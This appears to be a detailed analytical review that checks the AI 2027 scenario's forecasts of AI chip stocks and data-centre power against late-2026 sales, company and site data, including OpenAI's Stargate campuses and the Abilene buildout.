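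The more recent growth rates seem a better guide than the longer trend. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, which would give 66 million H100e by the end of 2026. But that period includes 2023, when sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. Even the more recent rates could be slightly high. Epoch AI reports some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant and could just be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

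With about 52 million H100e sold by the end of 2026, a one-quarter delay would leave around 41 million running, and a two-quarter delay around 32 million. Dean forecast 40 million. The choice of number format matters a lot for Rubin but makes little difference here, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

A count based on data centres gives another estimate of the world total, but I would put little weight on it. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the 60-odd sites in Epoch AI's database in July 2026 represented about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's working AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e in mid-2026, but sales data suggest that companies had bought only about 32 million by then. Some of the sites were still under construction, so the 12 million may include chips that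 had not yet been installed.

### How much power the chips need

Dean forecast that the world's AI data centres would require 15 GW in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of that year would take about 30 GW. Like Dean's totals, this is peak facility power, again calculated as 2.5 times the power of the chips. That is about 1,500 W per H100e, a little below the 1,700 W calculated from slightly earlier sales figures.

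The 30 GW is too high as a measure of delivered capacity because it includes chips that were waiting for installation. If 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running, they would need about 24 GW, and 12 million would need about 18 GW. The multiplier of 2.5 may also be too high. It comes from one type of Nvidia system, and a data centre typically needs only about twice the power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's guide to its sales data. A multiplier of two would reduce the 30 GW to 24 GW.

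Dean's forecast of 15 GW is right only if both adjustments apply in full. A two-quarter delay and a multiplier of two would give just over 14 GW. If either adjustment is smaller, the forecast is too low, and I think the most likely shortfall is 25% to 50%.

Other forecasters came closer for 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives about 21 GW for AI data centres that year, up from 4.3 GW in 2023. It also cites a projection from RAND, an American research organisation, of 68 GW by 2027, slightly above Dean's 62 GW.

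The sales data give a rough total for power use at the end of 2026. Chips sold by the end of 2025 have had most of a year to reach a data centre, so nearly all of their 30 GW should now be in place. If 41 million H100e are running, 21 million of them were added in 2026. These need 23 GW at about 1.1 kW each, the middle of the range for Blackwell systems, which brings the total to 53 GW. If only 32 million are running, the total is 43 GW. With the lower multiplier for the older chips, the totals are 47 and 37 GW.

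Another estimate of the world total can be made from Epoch AI's database of data centres, which covered 99 sites with a combined 20.4 GW of facility power at the end of November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September. Epoch AI had raised that estimate to 46% by 3 December. Dividing 20.4 GW by 0.46 gives a world total of 44 GW, while using September's 44% would give 46 GW.

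Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the coverage runs from 30% to 79%, so the world total could be from 26 to 68 GW. The true uncertainty is larger, because this range treats the 20.4 GW as exact. Based on the sites alone, either the supplement's 29 GW or the scenario's 38 GW could be correct.

The 44 GW estimate is also likely too low, because the chips outside the database are probably older. If they need a quarter more power per H100e, the total rises to 50 GW.

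The site estimate and the sales estimate share most of their evidence, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI calculates its coverage by dividing the computing capacity at its sites by the capacity in its sales data. Dividing the sites' total power by this coverage is therefore equivalent to multiplying the world's stock of chips, as estimated from sales, by the average power per H100e at the tracked sites. An error in the sales data would push both totals the same way.

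Allowing for all this, the best estimate for late 2026 seems to be around 45 to 50 GW. The supplement's 29 GW is very probably too low, since chips sold before 2026 account for 24 to 30 GW on their own and companies have installed millions more since. The scenario's 38 GW is somewhat low but within the range of reasonable estimates. Dean forecast the number of chips well, and nearly all the error in the 29 GW figure comes from the power per H100e. The higher total for 2026 also means that reaching Dean's 62 GW for 2027 requires much less growth than in the supplement's forecast.

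Three other figures of about 50 GW were in circulation by late 2026. They measure different things, and none is an estimate of the world's AI power in 2026. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reported that the International Energy Agency had counted 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW. That figure is announced capacity. According to a summary by the American Public Power Association, an August 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute put demand from all the world's data centres at about 50 GW, and projected that AI in the United States alone could pass 50 GW by 2030.

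### Whether the United States added 5 GW in 2025

According to a footnote in the scenario, the United States would add more than 5 GW of AI power during 2025. The sales data comfortably support this figure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has gone to the United States.

If installation takes two quarters, the assumption least favourable to the claim, the running stock reached 12 million H100e at the end of 2025. If that stock tripled over the year, as the number sold did, 8 million H100e were new, and about 5.8 million of those were in the United States. At 1 kW each, roughly the lowest figure for any Nvidia system on sale that year, they needed 5.8 GW. With a delay of one quarter, the same calculation gives 7.7 GW. Many of the new chips needed more than 1 kW per H100e, so the actual addition was probably larger.

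This is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 report, which put the total AI power capacity of the United States at around 5 GW at the time, according to the American Public Power Association. If so, adding 5 GW within the year would have meant building about as much as the country already had. Later sales data suggest that the 5 GW total was far too low. Applying the American share of 72% to the 18 to 24 GW that was probably running worldwide at the end of 2025 gives 13 to 17 GW, and the country can hardly have built most of that in four months. Epoch AI helped to produce both estimates, but the one from sales is newer and is based on counts of actual chips.

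Applying the same 72% share to the 45 to 50 GW estimated above gives 32 to 36 GW for the United States in 2026, close to the 33 GW in the scenario's chart. The scenario's world total of 38 GW was too low and its American share of 87% was too high, and the two errors cancelled out. The 72% is a share of computing rather than electricity, so the comparison is approximate, but 33 GW is still a good forecast.

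### The share of American electricity

In the scenario's chart, AI's share of US power is 2.5% in 2026. Dean put the share for December 2027 at around 3.5%. Dividing AI's power by the US total gives 2.5% for 2026 but 3.7% for December 2027.

The "share of US power" can mislead because it is a share of generating capacity, which includes solar farms at night, wind turbines on still days and gas plants that run for a few weeks a year. Most readers would take it to mean a share of the electricity Americans use. Average consumption is about 490 GW, little more than a third of capacity, so the same AI data centres account for a much larger share of it.

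| Date | US AI power in AI 2027 | Share of generating capacity | Share of average consumption, running flat out | Share of average consumption, running at 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33 GW | 2.5% | 6.7% | 4.0–5.4% |
| December 2027 | 50 GW | 3.7% | 10.2% | 6.1–8.2% |

The table uses an average consumption of 490 GW for both years. The last column is the most realistic because it uses the typical average load. By that measure, AI's share of the country's electricity is roughly twice what the chart shows.

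The higher figures agree with other evidence. In July 2026 Ostrovsky put AI at "only a few percent" of annual American power consumption, compared with 8% for lighting and 12% for air conditioning. A few percent in the middle of the year is consistent with 4% or 5% by the end. The scenario's total for December 2027 would bring AI's share close to that of lighting.

Official statistics usually cover all data centres, including those that store photographs, process payments and run company email. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a US Department of Energy report that all data centres together used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. That was a little over 20 GW on average. Dean's total for AI that year is 5 GW worldwide, so ordinary computing must have used most of the electricity that went to US data centres.

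When both shares are calculated from average consumption, AI alone in the scenario's 2026 uses about as much power as all American data centres did in 2023. Comparing the scenario's 2.5% directly with that 4.4% would suggest it needs only a bit more than half as much. The same Department of Energy report projects that all data centres will take between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. If the scenario's 50 GW materialised, AI alone could reach the lower part of that range.

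Dividing by generating capacity is useful for checking whether the grid could supply the peak, though it overstates what the grid can supply because many plants cannot run on demand. In the scenario, American AI power rises by 17 GW between 2026 and the end of 2027, while generating capacity rises by only 10 GW. This is possible because the grid has spare capacity for most of the year and runs short only during a few peak hours. Ostrovsky notes that if data centres partly shut down during those hours, giving up 0.25% of their annual energy use, the grid could free up 76 GW, more than four times the increase in AI power. Operators would first have to solve the technical problems of shutting down on request.

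## The leading company's share

To get from the world total to OpenBrain, Dean added one more number, the share of the world's AI computing that the leading company uses:

OpenBrain's power = world stock × leader's share × power per H100e

In December 2027, the leading company would have 15% to 20% of 100 million H100e. At an average of 620 W each, that share would draw 9 to 12 GW. The supplement's summary gives about 10 GW.

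### How the share grows

The share is hard to observe because the companies that develop AI rent most of their chips. Dean therefore listed chip owners and users separately. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle appear mainly as owners, and OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Google and Meta appear on both lists, but Dean assumed that they used only about 30% of their chips to develop general-purpose AI in 2024. Most of the rest ran systems that recommend videos, posts and advertisements.

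For the starting point, Dean used OpenAI's reported costs to estimate that the company rented 250,000 H100s on average during 2024 and 460,000 by December, about 5% of the world's 8.5 million H100e. Anthropic had an estimated 360,000, or 4%.

For 2027, Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would stay in the lead, and raised its share to 20%. Dean reasoned that fast-growing revenue would let the leading developers outbid everyone else. The share used by smaller American companies falls from 23% to 11%, and the rest of the world's from 18% to 11%. In a footnote, Dean calls this part of the forecast relatively uncertain and says that the "leading company" could stand for any of the top one to three.

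In the supplement, the world's stock of computing grows by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading company's share by a factor of about 1.5, so the leader's computing grows by a factor of 3.4 a year. At that rate, 460,000 H100e become 18 million in three years. Elsewhere the supplement has the share growing by a factor of 1.4 a year. The two growth rates for the share roughly match the ends of the 15% to 20% range, since rising from 5% to 15% in three years takes a factor of 1.44 a year and rising to 20% takes 1.59.

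### Whether the figures agree

The scenario and the supplement describe the same company but give it different amounts of compute until 2027. The last column of the table is the supplement's H100e count multiplied by the supplement's average power per H100e for each year's stock (830, 725 and 620 W).

| Date | OpenBrain's power as published | H100e in the supplement | Power those H100e would need |
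|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2 GW | 1.0–1.6 million | 0.8–1.3 GW |
| 2026 | 6 GW | 5.3–6.4 million | 3.8–4.6 GW |
| December 2027 | about 10 GW | 15–20 million | 9.3–12.4 GW |

The supplement puts the leader's average use in 2025 at 1 million H100e. For the training run from July 2025 to February 2026, it gives the leader 9% of the world's stock of 18 million, or 1.6 million. The scenario gives OpenBrain 2.5 million in late 2025, which would be 14% of that stock. At 830 W each, 2.5 million H100e need 2.1 GW, so the scenario's 2 GW follows from its own chip count, and the two documents disagree only about how many chips OpenBrain has.

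The 6 GW for 2026 seems to continue from the same higher starting point. Growth of 3.4 times would take 2.5 million H100e to 8.5 million, which would need 6.2 GW at 725 W each. The costs in AI 2027's 2026 chart imply a similar number. The chart puts OpenBrain's active computing at $200 billion and the world's at $1 trillion, and a fifth of the world's 40 million H100e is 8 million. The chart's power figures are slightly inconsistent with these costs, because 6 GW out of 38 is a share of only 16%. The supplement's 14% to 16% of the world's stock gives 5.3 to 6.4 million H100e.

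By December 2027 the scenario and the supplement agree. The scenario's 10 GW for OpenBrain is within the range from the supplement's tables, and its 17% share of the 60 GW world total is also within the forecast range. The scenario's OpenBrain therefore starts about four months ahead of the supplement's and grows more slowly in the last year.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published several years of figures for its computing capacity, measured as electrical power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025, roughly tripling each year.

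Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to H100e. It splits each year's added megawatts among the chips Nvidia was selling at the time, then divides by the power each type needs. This gives 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Computing grew faster than power because the new Blackwell chips do more per watt.

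Dean's chip counts for the leading company were very accurate. Averaging the start and end of each year gives about 245,000 H100e for 2024 and 1.06 million for 2025, close to the supplement's 250,000 and 1 million. OpenAI had 11% to 15% of the world's working AI computing, depending on how long companies take to install new chips, which is a little higher than the 9% Dean expected. The supplement projected that the leader's computing would cost $16 billion in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion.

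The supplement's power figure was much too low, for the same reason that affected the world total. OpenAI's 1.9 GW is probably IT power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the chance at 90%, partly because OpenAI would have surprisingly few chips if the figure were facility power. Adding cooling and losses at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 gives 2.3 to 2.7 GW of facility power, about twice what the supplement's 1.0 to 1.6 million H100e would need.

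The scenario's figure of 2 GW was much closer, in part because two errors partly offset each other. It gave OpenBrain 2.5 million H100e, 44% more than OpenAI had, but assumed each one would need little more than half the power it needed in practice.

### The other developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI also estimated how much computing OpenAI's rivals used. The table's power figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are calculated from the typical efficiency of their chips.

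| Developer | H100e the company owns | H100e its AI lab uses | 90% range | IT power for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 million (Google) | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | about 1.6 GW |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million (Meta) | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | about 1.1 GW |

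SpaceXAI, the owner of the Colossus data centres, was probably fifth with about 0.6 million.

The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, involves the most guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of the 5 million H100e Google had bought were running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Google's own Gemini models for companies. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models take about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall. Neither percentage comes from Google. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess that its AI lab gets about half of the company's working chips, with the rest going to advertising and recommendation systems.

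The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. As a rival, OpenAI has reasons to distort it, and the figure seems high given Anthropic's reported spending, which was only 42% of OpenAI's in 2025. If Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, that may explain part of the gap. Anthropic also rents many of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's but do less computation per watt.

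The counts also differ in whether they include computing for resold models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips outside the 1.9 GW, and including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent computing itself, so its figure already includes that computing.

OpenAI's lead was small by any of these measures. At a growth rate of 3.4 times a year, its lead in computing power was equal to about one month of growth over DeepMind and four months over Anthropic. The ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may well have been first.

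### Late 2026

No company has published a total for the end of 2026. The best available figures are outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year.

OpenAI's spending is consistent with that range. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If a gigawatt cost the same in both years, that would pay for three times the power, or about 5.7 GW. But the price of renting AI chips rose by around 30% in 2026, so the money may have bought less.

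Anthropic started from a lower base and grew quickly. In April it signed deals with Amazon and Google for several more gigawatts, to be delivered over several years, with Amazon aiming to have 1 GW running during 2026. It also agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e. Its computing bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, half of OpenAI's quarterly average for the year.

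EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic owes much more for the next year: $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. At the roughly $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid in 2025, this would cover an average of 5.4 GW. That average covers the year to September 2027, so Anthropic could well have been below 5 GW at the end of 2026.

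The amount of computing this would require is another reason to doubt that both companies reached the top of the range. At 830 W of IT power per H100e, typical of a Blackwell system, they would together have installed 8 to 10.5 million H100e during 2026, between a third and a half of all the AI computing that came online worldwide that year. This is possible, since both were growing faster than the industry, but it would be a very large jump from their combined share in 2025.

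Estimates for Google and Meta can only be extrapolations. If Google still owned a quarter of the world's working chips and DeepMind still used 46% of them, DeepMind would have 3.7 to 4.7 million H100e and about 4 GW of IT power. The same method gives Meta's lab around 2 million H100e. Meta also signed cloud deals in 2025 worth $7 billion to $8 billion a year, which could add another 0.6 million H100e and bring its power to 2 to 3 GW.

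OpenBrain's 6 GW is close to these estimates. If that figure is facility power, it corresponds to 4.3 to 5 GW of IT power. A leading company with 5 to 6 GW of IT power would be somewhat ahead of the scenario, and one with slightly less than 5 GW would match it.

The supplement's chip count for 2026 also looks right. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing capacity to grow about fourfold again, to around 7 million H100e. That may be slightly high, because Nvidia's GB300 did not improve on the GB200 for 8-bit work. If OpenAI added 3.1 to 4.1 GW of Blackwell systems, it would have 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e, close to the supplement's 5.3 to 6.4 million. That would be 13% to 21% of the world's working total, depending on installation times.

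These totals cover far more than the best-known campuses. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW of IT power in November 2026, about a seventh of the company-wide forecast. Counting only such sites can badly understate a company's capacity. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, predicts that OpenAI will have 2.2 GW by the end of 2027, barely more than the 1.9 GW OpenAI reported for 2025. FutureSearch adds up Abilene and other new campuses but seems to leave out most of the capacity OpenAI rents from Microsoft and CoreWeave.

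OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, which would exceed OpenBrain's 10 GW. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI's executives discussed revising their expectations for 2027 after candidates who favour limits on data centres won races in the November elections. The executives had not announced any cuts.

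### Owned, rented and contracted

Google owned the largest share of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, about a quarter, and Meta owned roughly a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. Friar described OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning". Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

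Dean's share for OpenBrain measures the compute a company uses, so real companies should be compared with it by use rather than ownership. By use, OpenAI fits best at the end of 2025, while at the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic are too close to say which fits better.

Contracts are larger still but are a poor guide to current capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $276 billion to three cloud companies, with about $121 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the companies deliver the capacity, but owes the money even if it leaves that capacity idle. Across all its suppliers, Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations came to $900.9 billion in November and run until 2045.

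OpenAI's comparable number is a projection. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found that the company had raised the computing bill it showed investors by more than 40% in five months. Because OpenAI's total is planned spending and the other company's is a legal obligation, comparing them does not show which company has secured more.

Some of OpenAI's contracts are for specific amounts of power, most of it years away. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the largest. The campus appears to be the one in Ohio that Radar Digital lists at 8 GW of IT capacity, to be delivered in stages through 2032. OpenAI also plans to contract 3.2 GW from the utility Georgia Power, with the first delivery in 2028 at the earliest. A headline about either deal could seem to put OpenAI at or near OpenBrain's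 10 GW a year early, but neither site is close to running at that scale.

Dean expected the leader to own about 6% of the world's AI computing after spending around $90 billion, and to begin building its own data centres in late 2026 and 2027. There are early signs of this. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, and OpenAI has made public commitments about future campuses that it will own and operate.

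The supplement also forecasts that the leader will design its own chips for running models. In August 2026, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) announced the first measured results from Jalapeño, OpenAI's first such chip. Ownership on the scale of 6% would still require a very fast change in 2027.

### Friedman's 70 GW

Dave Friedman, who writes a Substack newsletter, objected that OpenBrain would need an implausible amount of electricity. In his account, OpenBrain operates 100 million H100e by 2027, which would draw 70 GW continuously at full load. That is about a seventh of average US electricity use.

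The 100 million is Dean's figure for the whole world. OpenBrain has 15 to 20 million H100e in December 2027, so Friedman gave one company five to seven times too many chips. The 70 GW also implies 700 W for each H100e, which is the power rating of an H100 chip without its server or cooling. Most of the chips in use by 2027 would be newer and more efficient, however, so the two simplifications partly cancel. Dean's own world total is about 60 GW, close to Friedman's 70 GW.

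The objection fails even with less favourable hardware than Dean assumed. If OpenBrain's entire fleet were Blackwell systems, which need 990 to 1,160 W of facility power per H100e, the fleet would draw 15 to 23 GW. That is well above the forecast, but at most a third of 70 GW.

A reader made most of these points in reply. The reader multiplied the supplement's figures for August to December 2027, 18% and 80 million H100e, to get about 14 million. In the forecast, each Rubin chip is equivalent to six H100s, so OpenBrain would need 2.3 million Rubins, which would draw 7.7 GW at peak at 3,300 W each. This is lower than Dean's 10 GW because it uses a smaller world stock and assumes that every chip is a Rubin. The reader also said that the AI 2027 team had confirmed in a public Q&A that cooling and infrastructure were included.

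The same reply cites the supplement's section on power requirements for a forecast that the leading company will use 5.4 GW in December 2027. That figure is doubtful. The supplement's text puts the leader at around 10 GW, which is the safer figure to use. The number 5.4 appears there only as OpenAI's 2024 computing bill in billions of dollars. The reader guessed that 5.4 GW was an average and 7.7 GW the peak. That 70% ratio would be normal for a data centre, but the supplement labels its chip figures as peak power. Spread over 14 million H100e, 5.4 GW would be about 390 W each, far below the 550 W that Dean expected even for new chips.

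### Whether power is the bottleneck

A better version of the objection concerns how quickly anyone can get the electricity. In a discussion on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, one reader accepted that the supplement covers power but pointed out that it does not model the civil and regulatory limits on obtaining it. The reader argued that other customers have already claimed or queued for most of the grid's planned growth, so AI companies would have to outbid other industries and win permit fights.

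Dean calculated power from the number of chips, so a shortage of grid power would not reduce the number of working chips in the forecast. Dean's low figure for power per H100e made this omission more serious.

Through 2026, however, a lack of power did not keep AI capacity below Dean's forecast. The world's AI data centres probably had 45 to 50 GW by the end of the year, about one and a half times the supplement's 29 GW, and the leading company had at least roughly as much as in the scenario. A shortage may still have kept companies from building as much as they wanted.

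The argument is stronger for individual sites and for 2027. FutureSearch reports that 40% to 50% of the American data centres planned for 2026 face delays. A transformer can take up to five years to arrive in some markets, and a grid connection can take four to seven years in the busiest regions. Building a data centre takes another 18 to 36 months. OpenAI has also cancelled or paused projects in Britain and Norway. Companies can move to places with spare power or accept interruptions. In Georgia, OpenAI's agreement lets the utility cut the supply by up to 1,000 MW when demand is high.

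### The authors' own grading

When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found computing mostly on pace but did not assess power in its published discussion. By OpenAI's figures, the power prediction was also close. The scenario predicted 2 GW for late 2025, and OpenAI had 1.9 GW, not counting cooling.

The project averaged by category and put overall progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives computing more weight and raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%.

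The project's best guess was that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though it stressed how uncertain this was. In the scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-1 is trained with four times as much computing power as its predecessor.

A company can have as much computing as the forecast gave it and still fall behind on training if it uses more of its chips for other things. The supplement assigned 30% of the leader's computing in 2025 to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half for this and half for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. The forecast of OpenBrain's power is therefore a better guide to the size of a company's fleet than to the size of the model it would train.

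The project has also become more cautious about growth in computing after 2026. If the scenario ran at 65% of its original speed, the rapid takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project's newer forecasting model puts the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because the project expects growth in training computing and in the number of human researchers to slow. That model leaves out AI systems speeding up chip design, which the project says would bring the dates forward.

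Revenue is the one input that has moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. The grading put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. In a later comment on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be one of the graders wrote that the gap had since widened. In Dean's forecast, revenue allows the leading company to take a larger share of the world's chips.

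## Stargate: announced and delivered capacity

OpenAI's Stargate programme is the closest real-world match for the network of campuses that AI 2027 gives OpenBrain. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and its partners had announced eight American campuses totalling nearly 20 GW, but only the one in Abilene, Texas, was operating.

### What the partners announced

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, launched Stargate, a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The other founding investors were Oracle, a cloud computing provider, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) gives the planned investment but no power capacity. The 10 GW target comes from OpenAI's later descriptions of the same commitment.

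In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 GW. According to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), this brought the total "under development", including Abilene, to over 5 GW, enough for more than two million chips. OpenAI had not yet named the sites for the new 4.5 GW.

On 23 September, OpenAI (2025), Oracle and SoftBank named five more sites. Oracle would develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and the Midwest (later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin). These three sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene could together deliver over 5.5 GW. SoftBank would develop the other two with OpenAI, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas, and these could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months. A seventh site followed in Saline Township, Michigan.

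In September, OpenAI put Stargate's total at nearly 7 GW, including Abilene and some projects with CoreWeave. But the new sites and the expansion add up to 7 GW without the original Abilene campus or the CoreWeave projects, so the parts exceed the stated total. OpenAI did not explain the difference, though the figures for individual sites may be upper limits.

OpenAI expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025 and seems to have missed that date by a few months. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Targets 30GW AI Compute Buildout by 2030* (2026) describes a company graphic that showed just over 8 GW identified as of April 2026. On 29 April, OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed 10 GW, well ahead of a 2029 deadline.

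Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed contracts for more capacity than its goal. In January 2025 the partners had talked about investing and building. By April 2026 OpenAI described the original commitment as one to "secure" capacity, which is much easier to do early. At the time, Abilene had about 0.3 GW in operation. Bloomberg also noted that Stargate had by then become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans, so a total for "Stargate" depends on what one includes.

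The largest addition came in August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it would lease a campus at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. News reports give the campus's capacity as both 8 and 10 GW, and both figures are correct. SB Energy (2026), the SoftBank subsidiary that will build and own the campus, plans at least 10 GW of new power plants with SoftBank to support 8 GW of IT power. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028 and the last in 2032.

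Much of the Ohio plan is still conditional. Nvidia is providing credit support for the first 4.25 GW of IT power and has only an option on the other 3.75 GW. The project also depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. OpenAI will start paying when completed capacity becomes available.

The partners also mix facility power and IT power in their announcements. Vantage, the developer of the Shackelford site, lists it at 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) converts this to about 2 GW of facility power, because Texas summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. By the same conversion, a 10 GW commitment could mean 10 GW of facility power or, if it refers to IT power, about 14 GW.

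### Abilene, building by building

The Abilene campus has eight buildings, each designed for about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, builds the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The table takes its dates from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Facility power is IT power multiplied by 1.4, the peak PUE that Epoch AI uses for this site.

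| Date | Buildings working | IT power | Facility power | H100e | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 144 MW | 127,000 | Crusoe's announcement and satellite images |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 288 MW | 255,000 | state building filing and satellite images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 577 MW | 509,000 | estimate based on an Oracle post and satellite images |
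| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 865 MW | 764,000 | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | 1,019,000 | extrapolation from earlier buildings |

The finished campus would need 1,154 MW, which matches the 1.2 GW the partners planned. An earlier Epoch AI series gives slightly higher IT figures (105 MW for September 2025 and 211 MW for December) because it assumed 105 MW per building. The newer figure of 103 MW fits what Oracle reported.

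In April 2026, Epoch AI relied on satellite images alone and estimated that four buildings at Abilene were working, with 0.6 GW of facility power. It cut the estimate to 0.3 GW after Oracle posted on 22 April that 200 MW was operational there, which meant two buildings. The third and fourth buildings had looked finished from above since March, but satellite images show only outdoor equipment such as cooling units, not the installation of chips indoors. Fewer cars were parked beside these two buildings than beside the first two.

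The evidence for September 2026 is much better. Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said on the company's earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, "representing 618 megawatts". Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, which is reasonable because Oracle supplies the chips, not the buildings.

Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, and the figure of 824 MW for November is uncertain. Epoch AI based its estimate for Building 8 on the building's resemblance in March 2026 to Building 3 in September 2025. It assumed that Building 3 began operating in April, seven months after the September image, and added seven months to March to get early November. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months after the image, which would move Building 8 to late November.

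The interval could be even longer. Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centres and their power supply, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that Buildings 3 and 4 were not yet online in June 2026. If they started at the end of that month, Building 8 would, by the same reasoning, start at the very end of the year. Abilene's delivered capacity at the end of 2026 was therefore at least 865 MW of facility power, and probably 1,154 MW.

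### Power and pace at Abilene

Stargate's developers planned to avoid the queue for grid connections by generating electricity on site. At Abilene, Crusoe obtained a permit for a 360 MW gas plant. The most efficient gas turbines had waiting times of up to seven years, so Crusoe bought aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from aircraft engines. It ordered ten in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025.

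The campus still relies heavily on the grid, because a 360 MW plant could cover less than a third of its peak need. Epoch AI judged that an existing 200 MW substation, expanded in 2024, was enough for the first two buildings. The other six needed more capacity, and a new 1 GW substation was close to completion in January 2026.

Workers began clearing the land in May 2024, Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025, and the first building was fully operational in September, 16 months after clearing began. Cleanview says Crusoe finished two buildings within 12 months of starting vertical construction, faster than any other project it has measured. The second building probably took about three months longer than the first, since satellite images from September still show trucks and construction equipment around it.

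Crusoe began Buildings 3 and 4 in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they started operating at least two months late, while Cleanview puts the delay at three months or more.

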